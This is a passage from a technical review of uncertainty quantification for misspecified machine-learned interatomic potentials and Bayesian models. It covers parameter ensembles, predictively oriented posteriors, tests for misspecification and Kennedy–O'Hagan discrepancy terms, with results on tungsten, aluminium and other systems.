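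No posterior over straight lines can match the misfit at every point. The misfit is zero at x = −0.58 and x = 0.58, where the best line crosses the parabola, so a matching variance would have to be zero there too. But the variance of a random line is a quadratic function of x that is never negative, so if it is zero at two points, it is zero everywhere.

### Tests on simulated and atomic data

Swinburne and Perez first fitted a quadratic to 100 points on a sine wave. The three-standard-deviation intervals from Bayesian ridge regression missed much of the curve, while the ranges of the ensemble and the box contained it. They also minimised G directly, which is feasible for three parameters. This worked only when they added artificial noise, and it became unstable as they reduced the noise.

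The tungsten test used up to 129,853 energies and force components for training and 10,000 others for testing. The share of test values outside the range of the sampled predictions fell from 2% to 0.2% as the training set grew. The average absolute error implied by the box was 23% above the true one. If the two error distributions have the same shape, the predicted variance is about 1.5 times the true mean squared error.

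They obtained similar results for an alloy of four metals, with 120 parameters and 43,250 forces, although the box slightly underestimated how often large errors occur. A model of the energies of about 50,000 small organic molecules also gave a good match. Most of these tests compare overall distributions of errors and do not check individual inputs. For the alloy, however, a plot of predicted against actual errors showed wider ranges where errors were larger.

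The method assumes that new inputs resemble the training data. Swinburne and Perez report that it usually overestimates the error where data are sparse, but still recommend a separate check for unusual inputs.

### Properties computed from the potential

Users of a potential usually want a quantity that depends on more than one arrangement of atoms, such as the energy needed to create a defect, which is the difference between two energies. The errors in the two energies are often similar and largely cancel. One can account for this cancellation with a distribution over parameters, by repeating the whole calculation with each sampled potential, but not with a second model that predicts the error at each input, as in *DEUP*.

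Perez, Subramanyam and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Misspecified Machine Learned Interatomic Potentials*, did this for tungsten with 500 potentials sampled from the box. They compared the results with new DFT calculations of properties not in the training data. They report the average ratio of absolute error to standard deviation, which would be 0.80 if the errors were Gaussian with the predicted variance. Squaring each ratio before averaging gives the error-to-variance ratio.

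| Property | Cases | Absolute error divided by standard deviation | Error-to-variance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy of crystal structures | 12 | 1.21 | 1.7 |
| Volume of crystal structures | 12 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Resistance to compression | 13 | 0.89 | 1.2 |
| Energy of an extra atom in the crystal | 5 | 0.99 | 1.0 |
| Surface energy | 11 | 0.24 | 0.08 |

Most of these ratios are close to 1, even though the method has no calibration step, but the predicted variance for the surface energies is about 13 times too large. The cases within a row are not independent. Eleven of the twelve errors in the crystal energies have the same sign, probably because Perez and colleagues measured them all relative to the same structure.

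Every DFT value in the table lies between the lowest and highest of the 500 predictions. This test is less demanding than it may seem, because the range for the crystal energies is about six standard deviations wide. In the test set, 2.1% of individual energies and 3.3% of individual forces fell outside the range of predictions.

Overestimating the variance also makes predictions less useful. The rate at which atoms move through a crystal depends exponentially on the energy barrier between neighbouring sites. The least-squares potential overestimated one barrier by about 0.5 electronvolts, and the spread of the sampled potentials was about right. At 1,000 kelvin, an error of that size changes the predicted rate by a factor of about 330. Doubling the standard deviation would make the prediction nearly useless.

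Perez and colleagues also applied the method to MACE-MPA-0, a neural-network potential that covers 89 elements. They kept the network fixed and fitted a linear correction to its 256 internal features. Only 1% of the held-out energies fell outside the predicted range.

The box can include potentials that make no physical sense. Simmons and colleagues fitted a 91-parameter potential for aluminium and required every exact fit to keep the crystal stable against vibrations. They then sampled potentials from the box around these fits and discarded any that failed this requirement. Only 7.2% of 418 samples passed, because the corners of the box contain parameter combinations unlike any of the fits. With 684 parameters, 95% of 21 samples passed.

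Simmons and colleagues also required a neural-network potential to reproduce the measured stiffness of aluminium to within 1%. This requirement greatly narrowed the spread of the predicted stiffness but hardly changed the energy barriers for moving defects. They argue that the narrower spread does not hide any misfit, since the model can reproduce the measured values. That is reasonable for the stiffness. For the barriers, they compared predictions with and without the requirement, but did not compare either with DFT, so the result does not show whether either variance is right.

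### Choosing the posterior for its predictions

A more general approach is to minimise G itself, with a penalty to keep the result close to the prior. *Predictively Oriented Posteriors* (2025) develops the theory of such posteriors. In the version that Liu, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent*, use, the posterior is the q that minimises

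−Σ log ∫ p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ) q(θ) dθ + KL(q, prior),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Moving the logarithm inside the integral gives the ordinary Bayesian posterior. With unlimited data, the new posterior shrinks to a single setting if the model is correct, and otherwise generally keeps the spread that predicts best. For the constant fitted to x², this limit is the distribution of x² itself, with variance 4/45, which is the same as the ensemble of exact fits.

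To detect misspecification, Liu and colleagues measure the distance between the two posteriors' predictive distributions, then repeat the calculation on datasets simulated from the fitted model. If the distance for the real data is unusually large, the model is probably wrong. In simulations, the test became more powerful with more data and less powerful with more parameters. Their proof that the false-alarm rate is correct covers only linear models, excludes Gaussian priors, and depends on a convergence rate that nobody has yet established.

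When simulating many datasets takes too much computation, they compare the two posteriors by eye. In a simulated seismic survey, they reconstructed wave speeds in 441 cells from 256 travel times between 16 sensors. The posteriors looked almost identical with the correct sensor positions but clearly differed with wrong ones. The Bayesian posterior was then overconfident near the sensors but had the larger standard deviation in the centre, so misspecification does not make its variance too small everywhere.

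The spread of the fitted parameters depends strongly on how the predictions are scored. *Inference in the presence of model-form uncertainties* fits a line to 40 points on a curve and scores all 40 outputs jointly, as a single observation. The intervals widen as the curve bends more, which the paper attributes to the growing misfit. But the probability of the whole dataset, averaged over lines, can never exceed its probability under the best line, so the joint score does not reward spread. If the posterior is Gaussian, the residuals from the least-squares line drop out of the calculation, so the intervals must widen because the fitted line moves away from the prior. Scoring each output separately, as Liu and colleagues do, does reward spread. In the paper's comparison, it raised the total variance of the two parameters from 0.44 to 1.96.

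The same paper scores outputs separately in a model that leaves out part of the physics of how groundwater carries a pollutant. The standard posterior missed many of the 64 measurements, while the new posterior covered them and gave less biased parameter estimates.

These posteriors are harder to compute than ordinary ones. In the line example, estimating the joint score from 100 random parameter settings gave errors of up to about 600%, compared with 20% for the standard Bayesian loss, and a reliable estimate needed 10,000 settings. McLatchie, Sharrock and colleagues (2026), in *Gibbs representations of predictively oriented posteriors*, derive an approximation that standard algorithms can sample from. *Predictively Oriented Gaussian Process Posteriors* (2026) extends the approach to distributions over functions. For potentials with hundreds or thousands of parameters and almost no noise,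 the exact fits of Swinburne and Perez still need much less computation.

### A separate term for the misfit

Instead of widening the distribution over parameters, one can give the misfit its own term. Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian calibration of computer models*, write each observation as

y = g(x, θ) + δ(x) + ε,

where g is the imperfect model and δ is an unknown function, the discrepancy, with a Gaussian process prior. For the parabola, δ can learn the curve that the constant misses. The error then shrinks with more data, and the variance can differ from one input to another. If g is linear in θ with a Gaussian prior, the sum of g and δ is an ordinary Gaussian process, so its variance can still be wrong if δ assumes the wrong smoothness.

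*Learning about physical parameters* (Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan, 2014) examines this method with a simple machine that turns effort x into work. In the model, the work is θx, where θ is the machine's efficiency. Friction reduces the actual work to 0.65x/(1 + x/20), where 0.65 is the true efficiency. Without a discrepancy term, the estimate of θ is biased and overconfident. For example, if the efforts are spread evenly between 0 and 4, the estimate converges to 0.566. With 60 measurements and a noise standard deviation of 0.01, the true value is then about 150 posterior standard deviations away.

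Adding a discrepancy term δ(x) corrected the predictions within the range of the data, but did not by itself recover the efficiency θ. The data determine only the sum θx + δ(x), and δ(x) can offset any change in θx. Even unlimited exact data therefore cannot separate the two terms without information from the prior. In this example, one may know that friction is negligible at very low effort, so both δ and its slope are zero at x = 0. Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan recovered the true efficiency only when they put realistic knowledge of this kind into the prior.

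How much this objection matters depends on what the parameters are for. The coefficients of a tungsten potential have no physical meaning, so an arbitrary split between them and δ does little harm near the training data. The split matters more for extrapolation, because θx continues beyond the data while δ usually returns to its prior mean of zero. *Inference in the presence of model-form uncertainties* criticises discrepancy terms for this reason and favours putting an uncertain correction inside the physical equations. Fitting such a correction usually means estimating the distribution of its parameters as well, but this also needs strong prior information.

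For interatomic potentials, δ also adds computation. An exact Gaussian process for 129,853 training values needs a matrix with about 17 billion entries. Every simulation would also have to evaluate δ as well as the potential, which would lose some of the speed that was the reason for fitting the potential.
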